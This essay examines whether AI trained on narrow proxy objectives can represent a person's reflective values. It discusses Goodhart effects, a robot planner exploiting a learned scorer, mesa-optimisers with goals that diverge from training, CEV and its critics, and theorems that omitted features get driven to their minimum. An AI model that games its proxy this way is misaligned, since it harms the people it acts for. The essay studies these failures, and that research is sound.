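# Whether an AI trained on a narrow objective can stand in for a person's extrapolated values

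## What it means for a machine to stand in for someone's considered values

A person's extrapolated values are what that person would want if they were better informed, had more time to think and made fewer errors of reasoning. Anyone who acts for somebody else has to guess at these values. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade, because you suppose your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelf. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives this example and names three ways of extending a person's judgement: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better.

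Machines now do much of the guessing about what people would want. Social media feeds select what people read, AI assistants advise them, and some researchers want software to predict what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Nobody can write down a person's extrapolated values, so engineers train these systems on a narrow objective, a target that records only some of what the person cares about, through data such as clicks, ratings, survey answers and past choices. A system becomes a stand-in when people treat its outputs as the person's own considered judgement. How far a narrow objective can support that use depends first on which of the person's wants it records.

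### What a person picks, says and would want on reflection

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods she likes. But she will finish any bag of Doritos within reach, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how quickly she eats them and keeps ordering large bags. She ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

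With the bag open, she wants more crisps. This is her momentary preference, the thing she clicks, picks or rates highly at the time. If asked in early January, she might say that she wants to give them up altogether. After an hour's quiet thought, she would go back to the few small bags, because she enjoys them. This is her considered preference, which is what she endorses after reflection or after seeing how things turned out. Here her statement understates how many crisps she wants on reflection, while her behaviour overstates it, so replacing the pantry's sensors with a questionnaire would not solve the problem.

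People's choices also depend on when they are asked. *Exercise and the Timing of Snack Choice* describes an experiment in which people chose a post-workout snack either before or after exercising. Those who chose beforehand were about a third more likely to take an apple, while those who chose afterwards were about 39% more likely to take a brownie and more than twice as likely to decline both. People who have just exercised know something about their appetite that they could not have known earlier, so the apple is not necessarily the true preference. Still, an engineer who records choices at only one of these times has in effect chosen which version of the person the system will learn from.

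Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the gap into symbols. Let X stand for the person and the circumstances, D(X) for the choice the person actually makes, and D\*(X) for the choice the same person would make with all the information feasibly available at the time, a full grasp of the context and careful thought. The error is then

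ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X).

A conventional recommender system offers people what similar people chose. As Ludwig and colleagues point out, this assumes that ε averages out to zero once the system accounts for the person and the situation. The assumption fails for the pantry's owner because all her errors are in the same direction. With ten more years of data on her eating, the system could estimate D very precisely, but ε would be as unknown as before.

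D\* is a more modest standard than Arbital's. It limits the person to what they could have found out at the time, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal would have people know everything the AI knew. D\* is also more practical, because researchers can hope to observe something close to it.

### Proxies and the pressure on them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the values it should represent. Schools raise test scores because they care about education, and people count steps because they care about health. The pantry's proxy is the amount eaten. In formal models, true utility is the function that ranks outcomes according to the person's own values. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to maximise something on another's behalf. A utility function broad enough to cover everything that matters is too complicated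 to write down. A narrower one can be programmed into a computer, but it risks what Neth, following earlier authors, calls proxy failure, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true utility falls.

Whether this happens depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score highly on the proxy. The usual summary is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and how Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point. This wording is too strong, since many targets remain serviceable measures for years. It also doesn't explain why a measure fails, which can happen through several distinct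 mechanisms.

### Three tests for a stand-in

Three questions, in increasing order of difficulty, help to separate a good stand-in from a bad one.

- **The prediction test.** Does the system predict the person's present choices?
- **The reflection test.** Does it predict the choices the person would make on reflection?
- **The optimisation test.** Does it stay right when it searches for the highest-scoring option and acts on it, instead of merely predicting?

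Engineers routinely run the prediction test because it needs only data they already have. They hold back some recorded choices and check the system's predictions against them. The reflection test needs a record of considered choices, which hardly anyone collects. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the example of software that reads X-rays. Its makers usually train it on radiologists' reports, and some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A model that predicts their reports perfectly will also reproduce the errors they make when tired. Ludwig and colleagues suggest an indirect check, in which researchers give a small random sample of users further information and suggestions. People whose choices already reflect their considered judgement should be less inclined to change them. This seems a reasonable start, although the results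 would also depend on how stubborn or suggestible people are.

The optimisation test differs in kind because an optimiser selects its own options, whereas a predictor handles only those that ordinary life presents. Among thousands of candidates, the optimiser will favour those with the highest scores, including any whose scores are too high by mistake.

A system can pass the prediction test and still fail this one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the pantry's owner eats every small bag that arrives, and on reflection she values x bags a week at 6x − x². The pantry scores each possible order by the number of bags she will eat.

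| Bags ordered per week | Bags eaten (the proxy) | Worth to the owner on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −40 |

Suppose also that the pantry's records cover only weeks with between zero and three bags, and that it predicts her eating perfectly. Within those records, its score ranks every pair of weeks as she would on reflection, so an auditor who sampled from them would find nothing wrong. If the pantry can then order up to ten bags, it orders ten, and she eats all ten, as predicted, and is much worse off than with none. If the maker had capped orders at three, the same score would have moved her from one bag to three, and she would have been better off.

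*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves for a formal model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy is specified in astronomical detail. In the same model, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use a crude proxy to improve on the status quo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a proxy correlates positively with its target in some reference set of situations, the policy that maximises the proxy may not maximise the target. Designers therefore have to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face.

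Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the gap between predicting and optimising in simulated robots. One of the two researchers watched 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm trying to open a drawer, and marked the better clip in each pair or judged the pair too close to call. A small neural network learned from these labels to score the arm's behaviour. It reached 97% accuracy on labelled pairs held back from training, the highest of any scorer in the study. A planner then used the score to choose actions. At each step it generated 256 candidate plans, which were variations on a policy that imitated successful demonstrations, and gave more weight to those with higher scores. Under gentle search the drawer opened in all 20 runs. Under hard search it opened in none, and the true return, the simulator's own measure of success, fell from 851 to 216. The imitating policy had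 opened the drawer in all ten of its runs with no search. Hard search with a perfect scorer also succeeded every time, so the failures came from the learned scorer.

The problem seems to be the 55 pairs that the labeller could not separate. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With only the clear-cut pairs, correctly ordered, it never did. A planner that compares many similar plans needs a scorer trained on close pairs, and the labels included none. Another of their scorers was 88% accurate on held-back pairs, but its scores had a correlation of just 0.07 with true returns across the planner's own candidates. The experiments used small networks in simulation and two human labellers, and on a window-opening task harder search helped however many labels the scorer had. But they do show that a scorer can do well on the prediction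 test and fail completely on the optimisation test.

### The training objective and the goal that results

So far the pantry has pursued exactly the score its maker gave it, but a trained system may not. Training adjusts a model until its outputs do well on the training objective, and a flexible model may come to do this by running its own search towards its own objective. Researchers call such a model a mesa-optimiser. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the model's objective is not guaranteed to match the one used in training, because the two have to agree only on the training data. The book compares this to biological evolution, which "optimised" humans for leaving offspring and gave them a taste for sweet food. That taste helped their ancestors find scarce nutrition but now makes many people overweight.

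Suppose everything the pantry's owner finished during the training period happened to come in a foil bag. A model that had learned to order foil bags would then score as well on any test using the training data as one that had learned to order what she eats. The difference would appear only when the shop began to sell something in foil bags that she doesn't eat, such as cat food, and the first model ordered it.

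*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, normally, a trained system does not fully satisfy its learning objective, and that objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. There are thus two gaps between the system and the person, and a better proxy narrows only the one between the objective and the person. How often real systems acquire goals that depart from their training objective is an empirical question that the argument from possibility cannot settle.

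### On whose behalf the system decides

All of this assumes that the owner's values are the ones that count. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats that as an open question, which she calls the moral proxy problem. "Proxy" here means a deputy who acts for somebody. An artificial agent might act for what Thoma calls low-level agents, the individuals who would otherwise have faced the decision, such as the owner of a self-driving car. Or it might act for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control the behaviour of many machines at once.

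Often the choice makes little difference. If every driver would prefer all cars to be programmed considerately rather than selfishly, each has reason to accept the uniform setting a regulator would pick. Thoma argues that risk undoes this agreement between drivers and the regulator.

Many people would take a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. One explanation is that each extra pound matters less than the last. But some people remain cautious even when every unit counts equally, which Thoma calls pure risk aversion. In her example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and has a 50% chance of saving three people at the second and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Designers normally specify an objective function and have the machine maximise its expected value. If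 the function counts lives equally, the machine will choose the second accident, because it expects to save 1.5 lives there rather than 1. It will do the same even if the chance of success drops to 34%. Thoma thinks that many people, given time to deliberate, would save the one for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

The designer is in a different position because they decide many such cases at once. Over a hundred independent rescues, the cautious policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution therefore looks unreasonable to the designer, and Thoma concludes that a deputy for high-level agents should be neutral about risk, while a deputy for an individual should sometimes be averse to it. No compromise suits both, because the outcomes are independent and the cautious individual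 gains nothing from coordination.

A system could value every outcome exactly as a person does and still decide against that person's considered judgement, because maximising an expected score builds in an attitude to risk that the person may not share. Improving the proxy would not remove this difficulty. Thoma mentions two remedies, adjustable risk settings and a default set to the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes. Either would respect individuals who reasonably disagree, but the results would almost certainly be worse in total. Designing for the high-level agents avoids that loss, but it moves decisions that people used to make for themselves to companies or governments.

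Thoma allows that someone who faces the same gamble often enough also has reason to be risk-neutral about it. That exception probably covers the pantry's weekly orders. It does not cover the catering for its owner's wedding, where a manufacturer averaging over a million weddings would still prefer the gamble.

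## Extrapolating one person's values: Yudkowsky's proposal and its critics

Even a system that acts for only one person needs an account of what that person would want on reflection. Philosophers worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, because many of them hoped to define what is good for a person in terms of what that person wants.

### Advice from a better-informed self

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how philosophers came to give up the simplest view of well-being, that whatever you want is good for you. Someone may want to take a strong drug without knowing what it will do to them over the years, so perhaps what is good for them is what they would want with full information. Henry Sidgwick suggested something like this in 1874. In 1982 John Harsanyi added that the person should also reason with the greatest possible care and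 be in the right state of mind to do so.

But a fully informed version of you has different needs. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) describe someone who wants to go to the cinema. It would be good for her to look up when the film starts, but her informed self does not want to because she already knows. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's desire to prove hard theorems has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

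Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to ask the informed self for advice. On his view, your good is what you would want yourself to want if you looked at your actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati later named such views ideal advisor theories.

Shemmer doubts that this is enough, because the advisor needs some standard for turning what he wants for himself into advice for someone less informed. An advisor who has developed a taste for expensive wine would presumably not recommend it to the labourer, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. But to judge this, he must already know how much enjoyment counts towards a good life, which is part of what the theory was meant to explain. Requiring him to be benevolent doesn't help, since benevolence means wanting to promote the other person's good. An engineer who instructs an AI to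 advise people "for their own good" also leaves that good undefined.

### From a definition to a procedure

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looks for something worth asking a superintelligent AI to do. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this second sense his volition.

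Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everybody. It is what humankind would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that extrapolating humanity's values may require at least partly extrapolating individuals' values, and they call the one-person version personal CEV.

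Fred's boxes illustrate what it means to know more. Thinking faster covers someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Becoming the person you wish you were is more contentious. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he must stop Steve from hurting others. In fact, he simply hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This goes well beyond correcting a mistake about a box, because it gives one part of Fred authority over another. Arbital acknowledges that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

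Railton's theory and personal CEV also have different purposes. Railton's theory defines a person's good, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. Muehlhauser and Williamson present personal CEV only as a way for an AI to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is good for someone. An objection could therefore refute Railton's definition without ruling out personal CEV as a method.

A method does have to consist of steps that a computer could at least approximate. In a long comment under the paper, Yudkowsky compares the situation to programming a computer to play chess. A philosophy student might suggest telling it to make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones, which is true and gets the programmer nowhere. What the programmer needs is a test for a winning position and a way of searching through the possible moves. No computer can search all of them, but the definition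 provides something to approximate. For a person, the corresponding procedure has four steps:

1. Build a model that accurately predicts how the person makes decisions.
2. Separate the person's values, within that model, from their beliefs about the world.
3. Replace those beliefs with the AI's own, which are presumably better.
4. Run the decision again.

Yudkowsky (2003) had already put the core of this into symbols in a mailing-list post, *Constructing volition*. U(x) is how much the person values outcome x, P(x|a) is the probability they give to x if they take action a, and F(x|a) is how often x actually follows a. The person's decision is the action that maximizes the sum of U(x)P(x|a) over all outcomes, while their volition is the action that maximizes the sum of U(x)F(x|a).

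Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach that they believe is water. They think there is a 1% chance that it is bleach, but the AI knows it is bleach. Using invented numbers, say they value a drink of water at 10, a drink of bleach at −100, and water from the tap at 7, because getting it takes effort.

| Option | Worth, given the person's beliefs | Worth, given the AI's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
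| Drink from the glass | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 | −100 |
| Get water from the tap | 7 | 7 |
| Drink nothing | 0 | 0 |

The person reaches for the glass. The AI, with the same values and better beliefs, brings water from the tap. A system that passed only the prediction test would have handed over the bleach. (The calculation also assumes that the person is neutral about risk, which Thoma gives reason to doubt.)

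Values are harder to tell from beliefs than the table suggests. Wei Dai, to whom Yudkowsky was replying in that post, had objected that infinitely many combinations of values and probabilities lead to the same choices. If you divide the probability of something by ten and multiply its value by ten, the product stays the same, and only the product affects what the person does. So somebody who reaches for the glass might instead think there is an even chance of bleach, and value the water at 19.8 and the bleach at −2. The glass would still be worth 8.9. If the AI is certain that the glass holds bleach, both readings of the person favour the tap. But if it knows only that there is a 30% chance of bleach, the glass is worth −23 on the original reading and about 13 on the alternative, so the AI should bring tap water in the first case and pass the glass in the second.

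Yudkowsky answered that an AI need not rely only on watching what people choose. He imagined offering someone a choice between a spinner with a 10% chance of winning chocolate ice cream and one with a 90% chance of winning vanilla. Most observers would guess that someone who picks the first spinner likes chocolate more, though in theory that person could prefer vanilla and have odd beliefs about spinners. Anyone who could look inside the person's head would find one process estimating the chances and another estimating the pleasure. Yudkowsky also conceded that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions in the strict sense.

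This is a good reply if the AI can read minds. A system that learns from clicks and purchases can't, so Dai's objection still applies to it. Its makers could reduce the ambiguity by also recording what people believed when they chose.

### Sobel's objections and the parliament of selves

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable to identify a person's well-being with what they would prefer if fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether four of his objections also count against personal CEV.

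Your values change over time, and so would the advice of your fully informed self. The advisor extrapolated from you at twenty may disagree with the one extrapolated from you at sixty. Treating one of them as the authority looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one set of preferences against another. They might all agree, but that would need a separate argument.

Muehlhauser and Williamson respond by proposing a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and give some of them seats. The members would then vote and trade. One who cared a great deal about where to live, for example, could give way on other matters in return for support on that one. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* recounts, he outlined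 it for a different purpose in a short 2009 blog post, and it remained a sketch until Toby Newberry and Toby Ord wrote it up in 2021 as an approach to moral uncertainty. In a further comment under the paper, Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model yet offered. He thinks the only limit on the number of voices is what the available hardware can run.

A parliament will usually produce an answer, but the answer depends on who gets a seat and on what happens if the members fail to agree. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane, choosing members at random might lead to a "vote by the mad". Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with the fallback rule, which is recorded on Arbital. In Bostrom's original version, if the members fail to agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 99 of 100 members want things that are worth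 1 to all of them, while the hundredth wants to do something that the others rate at −100. Without a deal, each of the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the hundredth member everything in return for a promise of no harm, which leaves them with 0. Cederborg had a parliament of humanity in mind, but one embittered version of a person could presumably do the same to the rest. A different fallback would prevent this, but whoever chose it would also be deciding how much power a dissenting self should have.

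Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle comparisons between versions of one person when people don't accept it as settling comparisons between different people. That seems a fair question. Voting replaces the comparison with a procedure the person may find acceptable, which could be enough for a practical method, but it doesn't show that the winning option is what the person would want on reflection.

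Sobel also holds that you cannot judge some lives without living them, and that living one may leave you unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years in a monastery would probably find it hard to feel what a gambler feels at the table. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life after living many others is quite unlike living it, so the advisor may still misjudge it. The process could also drive the advisor mad. Requiring a sane advisor may not help, because perhaps nobody enough like you to speak for you would stay sane through the process.

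The parliament needs no amnesia, because no member lives more than one life. But this also means that no member can compare that life with all the others from experience, and members may overrate or underrate parts of their own. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit this, and think it could make a definition of someone's good fail, but that a method can tolerate such errors as long as the overall result is still good. One commenter thought that the worry about madness came from picturing the advisor as a human being, and that a program that evaluates lives need not be capable of going mad.

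Yudkowsky replies that the AI would work with an abstract model of the lives a person might lead, and would forget nothing. The model has to be abstract because simulating people in full detail might create them. He also doubts that living a life always makes you a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count in his volition as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the experiences he might have by his current values.

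But experience sometimes teaches people what they value. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) gives the example of someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it if they tried it. Heroin and kiwi fruit both create a desire in the person who tries them, but the AI has to treat the desire for heroin as a corruption of the person's values and the desire for kiwi fruit as a discovery about them. Using the person's current values to decide will often give the right answer, since most people already like pleasant food and dislike dependence. This rule helps less with having children or joining a religion, which change the values that would be used to judge them. Yudkowsky grants that his suggestion moves Sobel's difficulty into another problem more than it solves it.

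Finally, an advisor who has known something close to perfection might conclude that you would be better off dead, just as you might think the same of a future in which an accident had severely damaged your mind. The advisor would be judging your life by contrast with their own, and could be quite wrong about how good yours is. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this objection plausibly still applies to the parliament.

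Yudkowsky traces the advisor's contempt to people's well-known tendency to rate outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, with losses weighing 2 to 2.5 times as much as equivalent gains. Experimenters can use this tendency to lead people into circular preferences, so an AI would have to convert such ratings into consistent values anyway before it could plan with them. If the AI also gave the advisor an accurate model of the actual person's reactions, the advisor would recognise that an improvement in that person's life is a large gain for them. Another commenter adds that an advisor with such a high standard of living would recommend giving the person the same standard.

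These replies probably answer the objection as Sobel puts it, but they have a drawback. People often want to keep a house or a friendship because it is already theirs, and an extrapolation that removed every trace of the starting point would remove this attachment along with the inconsistencies.

### Path dependence and underdetermination

Even a person who makes no mistakes may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn and reflect on things. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing parents, and she reads two memoirs, one by an emigrant and one by a man who cared for his mother. If she reads the emigrant's book first, the carer's seems to her a story of wasted talent, and she takes the job. If she reads the carer's first, the emigrant seems to have abandoned his family, and she stays. She has the same information in both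 cases, and neither involves a false belief or a fallacy. Extrapolation is path-dependent when its result varies in this way, and requiring full information doesn't settle which order to use.

Shemmer describes a case where the evidence leaves room for disagreement. A person's fully informed self converts to a religion, which his information permits but doesn't require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no good reason to, even after hearing of this advice. Shemmer concludes that what would be unreasonable for the actual self limits what the fully informed self can justifiably want on his behalf.

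Yudkowsky expected some of these problems. He supposes that Fred comes from a remote island where nobody has heard of AI, and that Fred would need years of education before he could say how to build one. Different histories would produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of the difficulty. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred, who might accept it at once, accept it after a long education, or find it incomprehensible.

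When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down rather than guess. It should also need less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

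This works if extrapolations agree about most of the things that matter. Horne argues that they may not. In Horne's example, a woman nicknamed Greenie wants health, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a marine biologist, a conservationist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist with a strong sense of purpose and many close comrades, and her own desires need not rule this out. Some of these selves would find each other repulsive. Her present values are compatible with several ideal selves who want different things, so they don't settle what her extrapolated values are.

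One could choose among ideal selves by following the one closest to the actual self. Horne replies that several may be equally close, and that the ranking depends on whether closeness means keeping the largest number of present desires or the strongest ones. It is also odd to choose an advisor for its resemblance to the actual self, since people extrapolate because the actual self is often mistaken.

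Greenie's ideal selves could vote instead, but a vote can fail to produce a winner. Suppose that she has three of them, with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self A | Biologist | Banker | Conservationist |
| Self B | Banker | Conservationist | Biologist |
| Self C | Conservationist | Biologist | Banker |

Biologist beats banker, banker beats conservationist, and conservationist beats biologist, each by two votes to one. This is an example of Condorcet's paradox. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, leaves all three careers tied on three points. Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure could get round such technical problems, and suggests that a vote might tend to favour moderate careers over terrorism. But ordinary people would have no way to work out what their ideal selves had decided,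 and might not care if they learned it. An AI could count the votes for them, but it couldn't make them care about the result.

Horne concludes that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self to trust, so deciding what to do is partly deciding who to be. This seems right for Greenie's career. But it is awkward for anyone who wants a stand-in, because people turn to stand-ins largely when the person is absent, incapacitated or too busy to choose.

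### What accuracy can mean

Ludwig and colleagues treat a person's considered choice, D\*(X), as a single value. If several extrapolations are equally legitimate, D\*(X) is a set of choices, and the size of the system's error depends on which one the auditor uses. For example, a system that recommends banking to Greenie makes no error when judged against one ideal self but a large error when judged against another.

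A stand-in can still be plainly right or wrong wherever the legitimate extrapolations agree, and all of them rule out the bleach. Arbital makes a similar point about someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but one could sensibly help by offering all three toppings at once, finding out which the person enjoys most, or explaining the inconsistency and asking again. None of these options involves serving a poisoned pizza or refusing to serve the person until their preferences make sense.

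Where the extrapolations disagree, a stand-in can at best give an answer that at least one of them supports, and such an answer is better described as "defensible" than "accurate". The disagreement also limits how well any system can score on the reflection test. Suppose someone reflects on a series of yes-or-no questions, and on each question a proportion p of the legitimate routes lead to the more common answer. Two routes picked at random will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 80% of questions, p is about 0.89. Even a system that always gave the more common answer would then match a single reflection only about 89% of the time, and an auditor who recorded one reflection per person would count the other 11% as mistakes.

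It also matters who decides which extrapolations are legitimate. If a developer defines a person's considered preference as the output of its own procedure, the stand-in is accurate by definition, just as a bathroom scale would be if its manufacturer defined weight as whatever the scale displayed. This applies equally to proposals to have a language model do the extrapolating. A claim that the stand-in is faithful means something only if people who don't control the system have fixed the acceptable procedures beforehand. The person concerned should probably have the largest say, at least about which of their own desires to count.

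Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He exempts a superintelligent AI from this rule. Engineers who train a system on clicks or ratings cannot claim the same exemption, since their data contain little about how the person would change on reflection. Where a person's possible selves would disagree, a system that optimises a single score will also choose between them without showing the disagreement.

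Disagreement among the extrapolations also doesn't justify the pantry's order of ten bags of crisps a week. Its owner might settle on two bags after one afternoon's reflection and three after another, and neither answer would be a mistake, but no amount of reflection, in any order, would lead her to ten.

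## An objective that leaves out part of what a person values

The pantry's order of ten bags harms its owner because the score counts only what she eats, but she also cares about her health, her money and the space on her shelves. Any narrow objective leaves something out, often without harm. A shopper whose list omits salt still gets most of what she needs. In recent years several groups of researchers have tried to prove when an omission does serious damage. Their theorems are exact, but each depends on assumptions about the person and the machine that someone's extrapolated values may or may not satisfy.

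### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, and a person wants more of each. A cost function, which also rises with every feature, limits the possible combinations, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a lower bound. The machine receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the features, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

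Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers base the proxy on revenue and engagement quality. The best possible result is 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, the machine ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. They tried every pair of features as the proxy, and each time utility eventually fell below its starting level.

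They prove that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose the pantry has £40 a week to spend, its score counts only crisps, and it has settled on an order that includes £5 of vegetables. Spending that £5 on crisps instead would raise the score, so the order was not the highest-scoring one. The same argument works for any omitted feature that is above its minimum, however much the owner values it.

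This happens only if the omitted features compete with the recorded ones for something limited, which is a reasonable assumption because people have limited money, time and attention. The machine must also be able to vary the features separately, which is more doubtful. If the shop sells only ready meals with vegetables in them, the pantry can't cut the vegetables without cutting the meals. Many things people value are bundled like this. A more capable system will find more ways to separate them, so an objective that is safe for a weak system can be unsafe for a strong one.

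Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine could keep every omitted feature at its present level, each gain on a suitably chosen proxy would be an equal gain in true utility. The damage in their model therefore comes entirely from the objective's side effects on the features it omits. But it is hard to make a machine preserve many things that nobody has listed.

### A worked example with two features

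Neth reduces the model to two features, say happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the pair to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of happiness uses twice as much of the budget as the one before it, and the same goes for beauty. The best achievable state splits the budget equally between the two, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10. Then x and y are each about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

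Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the machine maximises x alone. It reduces y to zero, which still uses 1 of the 20 because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 19 for happiness, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

Whether the person has lost anything depends on where they started. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), in which the machine first uses the unused part of the budget and then trades beauty for more happiness.

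| State (x, y) | Budget used | Proxy (x) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first the person benefits, and the machine gets close to the best possible state. Then the trades keep getting worse. The last one gives up a unit of beauty for 0.08 of happiness, but it still raises the score. The person ends up 1.75 below where they began.

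Someone who starts at (2, 2) has a true utility of only 4, so they gain 0.25 when the machine takes them to the same final state. Even this person might have done much better if the machine had stopped early. If it raised happiness first, they would pass through (4, 2), where true utility is 6.

Neth defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest achievable true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. Here it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, wherever the person starts. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 for the person who starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, for the person who starts at (2, 2).

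Finding out someone's true utility function and maximising that instead is worthwhile as long as the utility given up to do so, c, is no more than the ideal loss. In this example, it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units of utility to teach the machine about beauty. Using a stand-in to save a person an hour of questions may therefore lose them more utility than answering the questions would.

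### When the person is bound to lose

Minimising the omitted features isn't always bad. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The machine drives x to zero and y to 5. This is also the best state for the person, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses up the same amount of the limit. Showing that proxy optimisation does harm therefore requires an assumption about how much the omitted features matter.

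Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the states that reach at least that level and that the cost function allows form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower bounds on features. Roughly, if the world is pushed far enough in any direction, it becomes either very bad or ruled out by the cost function. Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, optimising the proxy will bring the person's utility to that level or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

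The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, the machine would lower it to −10, even though this would raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32. True utility would then be about −5.7.

One of Neth's two criticisms of the condition is that it is too weak to show that anybody loses. It shows that proxy optimisation would be terrible if the lower bounds were low enough, but they might not be. The person who starts at (2, 2) gains even though Compactness holds, because beauty can't go below zero.

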